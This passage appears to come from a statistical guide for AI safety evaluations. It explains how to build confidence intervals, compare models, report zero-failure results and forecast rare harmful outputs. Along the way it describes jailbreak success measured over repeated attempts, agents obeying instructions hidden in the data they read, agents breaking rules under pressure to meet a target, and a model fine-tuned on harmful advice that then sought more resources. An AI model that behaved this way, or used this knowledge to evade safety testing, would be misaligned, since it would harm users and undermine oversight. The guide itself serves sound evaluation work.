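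Ignoring clusters is a bigger problem than choosing the wrong formula, and switching to Wilson's formula doesn't fix it. A 95% interval that is right 92.5% of the time is slightly too narrow. In Qiu's experiment, samples with the same number of problems, drawn from 20 templates, had intervals that were right only 69% of the time. When items are clustered, the number to compare with "a few hundred" is also closer to the number of clusters than to the number of items. The refusal test has 200 items but only 40 clusters, so Bowyer and colleagues' warning applies to it more than it first seems.

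### Mixed models and the cost of their assumptions

Keller and colleagues propose a third approach to generalized accuracy, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, for a refusal test, the model is

log[p/(1 − p)] = overall level + effect of the request

where p is the chance that the language model complies with one particular request. The "overall level" belongs to the language model. The effects of the requests come from a bell curve whose spread the analysis estimates from the data. With clusters, the team adds another effect for each group. "Mixed" refers to this combination of a fixed level with random effects.

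On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, averaging several trials per item gave wider ones, and the usual formula gave the widest. The accuracy estimates were similar. NIST says that in simulations the mixed model used the data more efficiently when its assumptions held.

The analysis also estimates how hard each item is, which can expose faulty ones. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the models found the questions. A safety team could use the same estimates to look for requests that every model answers, some of which may not be harmful.

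It can also separate variation between items from variation within each item. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. The logical fallacy questions were more alike in difficulty, but each model's answers to the same question varied more. Extra trials would therefore help more on the logical fallacy task, as the section on planning explains.

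The narrower intervals assume that the bell curve is roughly right, and refusal data may not fit it. A model may refuse most requests every time and comply with a few almost every time, which looks more like two clusters than one curve. The average failure rate then depends heavily on the assumed tail. Suppose the overall level is −4, so the model complies with a typical request 1.8% of the time. The average rate over all requests is 6.8% if the effects have a standard deviation of 2, and 4.4% if it is 1.5. With one trial for each of 200 requests and 16 compliances, the data can hardly distinguish these two spreads.

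In the example, converting the overall level directly into a percentage gives 1.8%, which is the failure rate for a typical request. The average failure rate over all requests is 6.8%, so a team that reports 1.8% as the average will greatly understate it.

A mixed model suits a team that has run many language models on the same items, with several trials each, and has someone who can check the fit. NIST notes that the method provides some ways to test its assumptions. For one model and one run, a clustered interval is easier to compute and explain. A team that uses a mixed model should report the ordinary interval beside the mixed-model interval, so that readers can see how much of the precision comes from the assumptions.

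### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian hierarchical model has a similar structure, in which each request has its own failure rate and these rates come from a shared distribution. The team also states a prior, which describes the values it considers plausible for that distribution's average and spread before seeing the data. The model produces a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true rate if the model and the prior are right. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

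These models are most useful when data are scarce, for instance with a dozen long agent tasks in four families. The estimate for a family with only two results is then based partly on the other families, which makes it less likely to be extreme. With so few families, though, the prior on the spread between them can determine much of the interval's width. The report should state the prior and give the interval under at least one other reasonable prior.

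### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces a formula with repeated resampling. For the refusal test, the team draws 40 groups at random from its 40, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the failure rate for this new set, repeats the process 10,000 times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With the compliances spread over seven groups as above, the interval runs from about 2.5% to 15%. The team has to draw whole groups, because drawing 200 single requests would ignore the grouping and make the interval too narrow again.

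There is seldom a reason to bootstrap a plain average. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated, Bowyer and colleagues found its intervals too narrow on small tests, and Arawjo advises against it below 100 items. The bootstrap resamples only the observed results, so if a small sample contains no instance of a rare failure, the resamples won't either.

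Some scores have no convenient formula, and the time horizons in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are an example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes half the time. It gives each agent a set of software tasks, several times each, and fits the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

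Here t is how long the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon.

The set has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR (2026) resamples families, then tasks within the chosen families, then attempts at each chosen task. It refits the curve to each resample and takes the range of the resulting horizons. The refusal team could do the same with groups, wordings and trials.

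The intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction. In January 2026 METR gave Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and stressed that the interval should be taken seriously. The upper end is so high because the set had few long tasks, so leaving out some that the model failed can move the estimate by many hours. When METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks that month, the upper end for this model fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

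Better models soon made the intervals wide again. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, which use new, harder tasks. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks.

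Resampling tasks shows how much the choice of tasks matters, but it keeps the form of the curve and the human times fixed. METR examined both in March. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, which made the fitted curve slope more gently. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change could only improve the model's results. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Correcting for errors in the human times might lower the horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. It found that most reasonable choices gave horizons inside its published intervals, and it still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

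Outside analysts have tested the same assumptions. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in the human times, which widened the intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts as well raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the horizons, which many forecasts rely on, changed by less than 10% in every version. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) let the curve bend and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A bootstrap of the original curve can't reveal this, because it fits the same formula to every resampled set.

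### What to report

A complete result for the refusal test takes a few lines:

> The model complied with 16 of 200 requests (8.0%), each tried once. The 95% confidence interval for the compliance rate on requests of this kind is 3.6% to 17.0%. The requests come in 40 groups of five, with an estimated correlation of 0.5 within groups, so we used Wilson's method with an effective sample size of 67.

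Miller suggests giving the standard error in brackets and the number of clusters next to the number of questions. Reporting the number of clusters is worth adopting everywhere, because it lets readers notice when a test's 1,000 items come from only six sources. Arawjo prefers intervals to standard errors, which encourage readers to assume a bell curve. Arawjo's advice is better for failure rates because their intervals can be asymmetric. For example, a rate of 8.0% can have an interval from 3.6% to 17.0%, which readers can't recover by adding and subtracting the same number.

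The NeurIPS guidance in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* also asks authors to explain how they computed their error bars and what they assumed. It allows bars of one standard error if authors label them as such, and warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

The first table below matches methods to situations. The results in its last column all assume an observed failure rate of 8.0%.

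| Situation | Method | Refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of unrelated items, rate not near 0% or 100% | Normal or Wilson; they nearly agree | Does not apply |
| A few hundred unrelated items or fewer, or a rate near 0% or 100% | Wilson, or Bayesian with a uniform prior | 5.0% to 12.6%, if the groups did not matter |
| Items in groups, with at least 20 or so groups | Clustered standard error | 1.5% to 14.5% |
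| The same, with a low failure rate | Wilson with the effective number of items | 3.6% to 17.0% |
| Fewer groups than that | ρ from a pilot or earlier results, or a Bayesian hierarchical model | Does not apply |
| Several trials per item | Average each item's trials first, then cluster | 1.9% to 14.1% with five trials |
| A claim about this fixed list only | Variation within items, from repeated trials | 6.9% to 9.1% with five trials |
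| Many models on the same items, several trials each | Mixed model, with the ordinary interval beside it | Does not apply |
| A score that is not an average, such as a time horizon | Bootstrap over groups, items and trials | Does not apply |

The second lists common faults and how to correct them.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled error bars | "8.0% ± 1.9" looks like a 95% interval, but one standard error each way covers only about 68% | State the level and whether the bar is a standard deviation, a standard error or an interval |
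| Trials counted as items | Five runs of 200 requests appear to give 1,000 observations | Average the trials of each item first |
| Groups ignored | The refusal test's interval is 7.5 points wide instead of about 13 | Cluster on the request, passage, repository or task family |
| Impossible values | One failure in 50 gives a normal interval from −1.9% to 5.9% | Use Wilson's method, which gives 0.4% to 10.5% |
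| Estimand missing | Readers apply an interval for a fixed list to new requests | Add "on these 200 requests" or "for requests of this kind" |
| Bootstrap without its levels | Readers can't tell whether the team resampled groups, items or only runs | List every level that the team resampled |
| Model assumptions missing | A narrow interval may come mostly from the assumed curve or prior | State them and give a second interval that does not rely on them |

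## Comparing two models without mistaking noise for a difference

Many safety decisions depend on comparing two scores. A developer may want to know whether an update weakened a model's refusals, or which of two agents is better at breaking into computer networks. Comparing the scores' separate confidence intervals can lead to the wrong conclusion even when each interval is sound, so the developer needs a confidence interval for the difference between the scores.

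### Paired differences

Suppose models A and B each try the same 200 hacking tasks once. A solves 120 and B solves 112, so A leads by 4 percentage points.

| | B solves the task | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves the task | 106 | 14 |
| A fails | 6 | 74 |

The models had the same result on 180 tasks, so A's lead comes entirely from the other 20. The team gives each task a difference of 1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. These differences average 0.04, and their standard error is

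paired SE = standard deviation of the differences / √n = √[(14 + 6)/200 − 0.04²] / √200

This comes to 2.2 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −0.3 to 8.3 points. A is probably better, but the interval includes zero, so the two models could be equally good.

A team that had only the two totals would need the unpaired formula, √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which gives a standard error of 4.9 points and an interval from −5.7 to 13.7. That formula assumes that A and B were tested on separate sets of tasks, one of which could have been easier. When both are tested on the same tasks, a hard set lowers both scores and hardly changes the difference between them.

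The gain depends on the correlation between the two models' results, which is 0.80 here. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular tests. When the two standard errors are about equal, correlations in that range make the interval 16% to 45% narrower without collecting more data. Miller recommends reporting the difference, its standard error, its interval and the correlation for each pair of models.

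The earlier warnings about groups and repeated trials still apply. If the 200 tasks came in 40 groups of five, and all 20 disagreements fell in five of those groups, the standard error could rise from 2.2 to 4.8 points.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the models disagree. If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With b tasks solved only by A and c solved only by B, the test statistic is

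(b − c)² / (b + c) = (14 − 6)² / 20 = 3.2

A value above 3.84 would be significant at the 5% level. The p-value, the chance of a split at least this uneven between equally good models, is about 0.07. With so few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, which gives 0.12. The same exact calculation gives 0.04 for a split of 15 to 5.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied the exact test to a small Llama model and a version that used less precise arithmetic to save memory. The lower-precision version scored 0.79 points lower across several benchmarks. That drop was too small to detect when they treated the two scores as independent, but the item-by-item test gave a p-value of about 0.00002. Their test was one-sided, meaning it could detect only a decline. This is reasonable for checking an update, as long as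 the team chooses the direction before seeing the results. For A and B, a one-sided test would halve the exact p-value to 0.06.

A report on A and B needs only a few lines:

> Model A solved 120 of 200 tasks and model B solved 112. A alone solved 14 and B alone solved 6. A's lead is 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 8.3; exact McNemar test, p = 0.12). We cannot tell from these results which model is better.

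### Why overlapping intervals can mislead

Many readers assume that two scores don't really differ if their confidence intervals overlap. The Canadian institute's post for the AAIMES Network nearly states this as a rule when it suggests that a score of 87 out of 100 may be no better than one of 83.

The conclusion is right for 100 questions. Even if the better model solved every question the other did plus four more, that 4-to-0 split would have a p-value of 0.125. If the models had instead scored 83% and 87% on 1,000 questions, their intervals, 80.7% to 85.3% and 84.9% to 89.1%, would still overlap. But even if the two models had answered different sets of questions, the interval for the difference would run from 0.9 to 7.1 points, which excludes zero.

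The rule fails because it adds the two margins of error together, as if both scores were likely to be off by the full margin in opposite directions. Two equally wide intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart. If the models are tested on separate items, a gap of 2.77 standard errors is significant. If they are tested on the same items and their scores on those items have a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 1.96 is enough.

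A reader also can't work out the answer from the two separate intervals. Suppose A and B had again solved 120 and 112 tasks, but disagreed on only ten, with A solving nine of those. Their separate intervals would be the same as before, but the interval for A's lead would run from 1.0 to 7.0 points.

If two correctly computed intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant. Checking for overlap can therefore mislead only by making a significant difference look like no difference. When the question is whether an update made a model more dangerous, that error is falsely reassuring.

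### When "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a developer updates a model and repeats the refusal test to check that the safeguard still works. The old version complied with 16 of the 200 requests and the new one complies with 19. Eight requests succeeded only against the new version and five only against the old one. The p-value is 0.58, so the developer reports no significant change.

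However, the 95% interval for the change runs from −2.0 to 5.0 points, even before correcting for the groups of similar requests. The failure rate could have risen from 8% to 13%.

To show that behaviour stayed about the same, the developer needs an equivalence test. It sets a margin, the largest change it would accept, then runs two one-sided tests to rule out an increase or a decrease larger than that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within the margin in both directions. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% false-positive rate.

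Here the 90% interval runs from −1.5 to 4.5 points, so the update fails with a margin of 2 points. It would pass with a margin of 5, but that would allow a failure rate of 13%. A developer that picks the margin after seeing the interval can always pass. If the true failure rate has not changed and the two models disagree as often as they did here, the developer would need about 1,400 requests for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin. If only an increase matters, the developer can ignore the lower end of the interval.

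Developers rarely set margins in advance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance, or with item-level results for the tasks behind the claim. Singh concluded that readers could not check the claims, not that they were false.

A difference can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds, and preregistered a margin of 2 points, within which a difference would count as negligible. Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. With about 60,000 scored responses, both effects were significant but within the margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models' scores differed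 significantly between the languages, but by less than 5 points, within the margin of 10. A margin of 10 points may suit puzzles, but in the refusal test it would allow the failure rate to more than double.

Two models with equivalent average scores can also differ on individual items, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. In a refusal test, the compressed model might refuse some requests the original answered and answer others the original refused. The report should give the number of disagreements in each direction, such as the eight and five above, as well as the net change.

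An equivalence result also holds only for the conditions tested. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained one copy of a small Qwen model on correct medical advice and another on advice that was 75% subtly harmful. Kaplan measured how often each copy declined chances to gain more resources or access than its task needed. When the models reasoned before answering, their rates were within 3 points of each other, though that figure doesn't account for differences of up to about 3 points between servers. With reasoning switched off, the rate for the copy trained on harmful advice was 30 points lower. A developer that tested only with reasoning on would have had a good equivalence result and missed the 30-point difference.

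Kaplan's 5-point reference margin was not fixed before the measurements. But Kaplan also reports the smallest range around zero that contains each 90% interval, so readers can apply their own margin. Any report that finds no difference could include this range.

### Many comparisons at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in about one of every 20 comparisons between models that don't differ. Kaplan compared 40 model configurations with themselves, using two independent samples of each. In two of the 40 comparisons, the interval for one of the measures excluded zero, which is the number expected by chance.

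Safety reports can easily contain many comparisons. Six models make 15 pairs, and comparing each pair across four risk categories and three prompts gives 180 comparisons. If the models were all equally safe, about nine of these would still look significant at the 5% level. A report that mentioned only those nine would make chance results look like real differences.

The simplest way to avoid false alarms from multiple comparisons is to name one main comparison before the test. For the rest, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method limits false alarms to the same rate but misses fewer real differences. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With four comparisons, it checks the smallest against 0.05/4, the next against 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

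Suppose an update raises the failure rate in four risk categories, with p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. Three are below 0.05. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0125, so only the smallest passes. Holm's method uses a threshold of 0.0167 for the second-smallest p-value, so 0.015 also passes, and 0.025 for the third, so 0.03 fails.

These corrections make it harder to detect real harm, so a team should not dismiss the category with a p-value of 0.03. It can describe the result as unconfirmed and test that category again on new requests. To claim that the safeguard held in all four categories, the team needs the update to pass an equivalence test in each one. These tests need no such correction, because the team cannot make the claim if the update fails any of them.

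Counting the benchmarks each model wins doesn't replace testing whether the differences are statistically significant. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model leads on two of three benchmarks, but the only significant difference is the other model's lead on the third, which has 5,000 questions.

### Uncertainty in rankings

A leaderboard gives each model one rank, even when the difference between neighbouring scores could be noise. Adding one error bar per model can't in general settle every comparison because, as Wang points out, the error in a difference depends on which two models are compared.

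Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, give each model a range of ranks instead. They run paired tests on every pair and apply Holm's correction. For M models,

best possible rank = 1 + number of models that are significantly better

worst possible rank = M − number of models that are significantly worse

Suppose a model C solves 80 of the 200 hacking tasks and is significantly worse than both A and B. Then C ranks third, and A and B could each rank first or second. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls pairs like A and B "statistically unresolved", which is a better label than "tied" because one of them may well be ahead.

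The number of tests grows quickly with the number of models. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) uses results from 395 models, and comparing every pair in both directions requires 155,630 one-sided tests. Correcting for that many tests leaves the order of many neighbouring models unresolved unless the benchmark is very large.

The ranges also depend on the quantity being estimated. Neuhof and Benjamini used results from 15 models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 57 subjects, and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model's range shrank to a single rank. When they treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects, as they must for the ranges to apply to new subjects, the ranges were wider and overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth.

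### Whether agent safety benchmarks agree

Rank ranges cover the uncertainty within one benchmark. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examines whether four benchmarks rank the same 12 models similarly. AgentHarm measures whether agents carry out harmful tasks for a user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. ODCV-Bench measures whether agents break rules under pressure to meet a target. The table gives the percentage of unsafe results for four of the models, with 95% intervals.

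| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 (1–13) | 100 (98–100) | 0 (0–7) | 24 (16–34) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 (2–16) | 100 (98–100) | 0 (0–7) | 12 (6–20) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 (2–16) | 100 (98–100) | 0 (0–7) | 45 (35–56) |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 (60–84) | 40 (34–46) | 2 (0–10) | 67 (56–76) |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. The intervals are far apart, so sampling error can't explain the reversal.

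Li and colleagues measured overall agreement among the four benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match and 0 when they don't agree at all. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), below the average of about 0.25 for four random rankings. In pairwise comparisons, the strongest relationship was between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, where models that did worse on one tended to do better on the other. Its p-value was 0.016, but with six pairs the threshold for the smallest p-value under Holm's method is 0.0083, so this relationship may be chance.

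A high p-value doesn't show that the rankings are unrelated, just as it doesn't show that a safeguard is unchanged. The comparison covers only eleven models, and InjecAgent barely separates them, because ten scored 0% and the other scored 2%. GPT-5.4 also graded every model on AgentHarm, including itself. The individual reversals are stronger evidence than W. Most strikingly, three models failed every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test the same kind of risk. A developer that reported only one of them could make the same model look fully vulnerable or fully resistant, depending on which it chose.

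### Comparing scores from different reports

Readers often have to compare scores that different teams published separately. If both teams tested in the same way, the unpaired formula works, even if they drew different random samples from the same set of questions. Usually the scaffold, number of attempts or grader differs, so the two scores estimate different quantities, and a confidence interval can't correct for that.

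The number of attempts per request can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study in which one method of getting past a model's safeguards succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%. The first method was scored on the best of 392 responses per request, but the second on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 succeeds 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a small Llama model harmful requests with no attack, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best attack in an earlier study of that model had reached 88%, though with a different grader.

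Using the same grader for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both comply half the time, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured compliance rates are 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the grader misses more of the first model's compliant responses and wrongly marks more of the second model's responses as compliant.

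Changing the grader can change how methods rank. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attack methods on three small models. One method ranked first, with 96.0% success, when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success. It ranked last, with 2.7%, when a language model judged whether the response contained specific and convincing help. Many of the responses counted as successes under the first grader only reworded the request. The study used only 50 requests and did not test for significance, but a 93-point gap is large enough not to need a test.

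Question format also affects scores. Gringras gave models the same items as multiple-choice and as open questions. Scores changed by about 5 points on a bias test, 9 on a general knowledge test and 20 on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but only 1 on a factual recall test. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the whole procedure and not just the wording. One scaffold dropped the answer options when it divided a question among several copies of the model, so a team could change the format of its test without noticing.

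Two reports may not be comparable even if both give an attack's best result. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that some attacks depend much more on their settings than others, so the best result can be typical for one attack and rare for another.

The most reliable way to compare the two models is to run both again with the same items, scaffold, number of attempts and grader, and to check the grader's accuracy separately on each model's responses. If both teams have released their responses, a reader can at least grade them all in the same way and count the same number of attempts per request. If a reader has only the two published scores, it is better to list them with the conditions of each evaluation than to rank the models.

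## Reporting low failure rates: zero counts, grader errors and risk thresholds

Suppose the developer retrains the model and the new version refuses all 200 requests. The failure rate is 0%, and the simple formula for the standard error also gives zero, as if the model were certain never to comply. With so few failures, the team needs a different way to express uncertainty. It also has to define a trial and measure the grader's error rate more carefully, because small errors in either can be larger than the failure rate.

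### The rule of three

If the model complies with a share p of requests of this kind, it refuses any one request with probability 1 − p, and all n independent requests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. For 200 requests that is 1.5%. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 independent requests with no failures.

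| Requests, all refused | 95% upper bound | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.49% | 82% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the rule in a medical journal in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied it to eight AI evaluation suites. The largest had 2,100 items, so a clean result on any of them would not rule out a true failure rate of 0.1%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 items, and seven of the eight suites have that many. A clean result on a public benchmark can therefore be good evidence against common failures but almost none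 against rare ones.

The report should state whether its upper bound is one-sided or comes from a two-sided interval. The rule of three is one-sided, with the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end. Standard software often computes a two-sided interval, with 2.5% at each end. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that when the count is zero, the lower end can't be wrong, so the "95%" interval has 97.5% confidence. For zero failures in 200 requests, the upper end of that interval is 1.8%, compared with 1.5% from the rule of three.

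An upper bound is deliberately cautious, so it misleads readers who treat it as a best estimate. If the 200 requests cover four risk categories with 50 requests each, the bound for each category is 5.8%. Averaging the four bounds gives 5.8% for the whole test, although the bound from all 200 requests is 1.5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds in this way when analysts combine bounds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and to use the full range of plausible rates, taking into account what the team knew before the test. The result depends on the prior, however. For 0 in 200, the average plausible rate is 0.50% with one common neutral prior and 0.25% with another. A report can give the upper bound for judging safety and, if someone needs to calculate expected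 harm, add the average plausible rate and state the prior used.

### Which trials count as independent

If the team repeats each of the 200 requests five times and still finds no compliance, treating this as 0 in 1,000 gives an upper bound of 0.3%. That bound is valid for the average failure rate on these 200 requests, but not for requests of this kind in general. If the model always complied with 1% of such requests, there would be a 13% chance that none of them were among the team's 200, and repeating the 200 would not change that chance.

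Grouping the items weakens the evidence further. If the five wordings of a request always gave the same result, the test would have only 40 independent results, and the bound would be 7.2%. With the correlation of 0.5 from the earlier run, the effective number of items is 67 and the bound is 4.4%. Kaur calls using the effective number a rough shortcut and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ between groups. For the refusal test, that model gives a bound of about 3.2%.

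The team can't estimate the correlation from a clean result, because 200 identical outcomes contain no information about whether groups differ. It has to take the correlation from an earlier test or report the worst case of 7.2%.

A report also has to count failures and trials in the same unit. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all. Readers can compute an interval for the share of prompts with a harmful response (0.3% to 3.1%), but not for the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience, because the card doesn't give that count.

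When an expert attacks a model by hand, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages, because each message is based on the reply to the last. A single campaign can still be strong evidence if it distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If it would instead break 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur therefore wants evaluators to try their attacks on a model known to be unsafe and report how often they succeed. This check is worth copying, since without it nobody can tell whether an attack failed because the model is safe or because the attack is weak.

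### Repeated attempts

A user who gets a refusal can ask again. If each attempt at a request has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

When p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1% for one attempt, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts, p must be below 0.001%, and the team would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to show that it is. A report therefore needs to state how many attempts the test allowed and whether the attacker could change the wording between them.

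The formula needs the chance for one particular request. An average over many requests can't replace it, because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others, and extra attempts gain nothing on those that the model always refuses. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If a share S of requests has failed at least once in n attempts, their estimate for a larger number N is

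1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α

The team estimates α from how the failures are spread over requests. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of producing a failure, so extra attempts help the attacker less. If 30% of requests have produced a failure within 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 56% with an α of 0.2 and 72% with an α of 0.4.

When Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000 attempts, their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A ranking based on single attempts may therefore be wrong for a persistent attacker.

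Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared a typical shallow test, which used three responses per prompt at temperature zero, with deeper sampling at temperatures up to 0.8. Models with similar scores on the shallow test could have substantially different failure rates on the deeper one. Some of that difference may come from the temperature, and Broadwater also counted incoherent responses as failures. Broadwater warns that responses from the same service may not be fully independent, which would make the usual confidence intervals too narrow.

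Repetition also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags 4% of harmless responses, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless responses 98% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues asked a small Llama model each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any attack. A search for refusal phrases counted at least one success on every request, while a language model grader did so on half. The responses included incoherent and unrelated text, which the search counted as a success because it contained no refusal phrase. A team that reports the best of many attempts should have people read the responses that decided the result.

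### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A service may receive billions of requests, far more than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict failures at that scale from a small test. They use the fact that even a request the model refuses almost every time has some chance of being answered, and that this chance varies between requests. Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests most likely to be answered.

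The team first estimates, for each test request, the probability p that the model's response shows the harmful behaviour. It then converts each of the ten highest probabilities to a score, −ln(−ln p). Finally, it fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare such a request is, and extends the line to larger numbers of requests. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

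Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.01% chance of success and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold. That gives a forecast of 0.6% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against samples of 10,000 to 90,000. Across these settings, the forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The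 forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a risk needs attention, but too rough for checking a precise limit. Errors were much larger in the tests of the riskiest request, averaging 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a team can calculate without sampling. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and searched them for a keyword. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

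The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same source, and that users don't adapt to the model's replies. Attackers do adapt, so the forecast may be too low for them. The forecast also has no interval, and it depends on only ten values, which could change with another sample of requests. Jones and colleagues tested the method over increases of at most a thousandfold, so a forecast for billions of requests goes well beyond their evidence.

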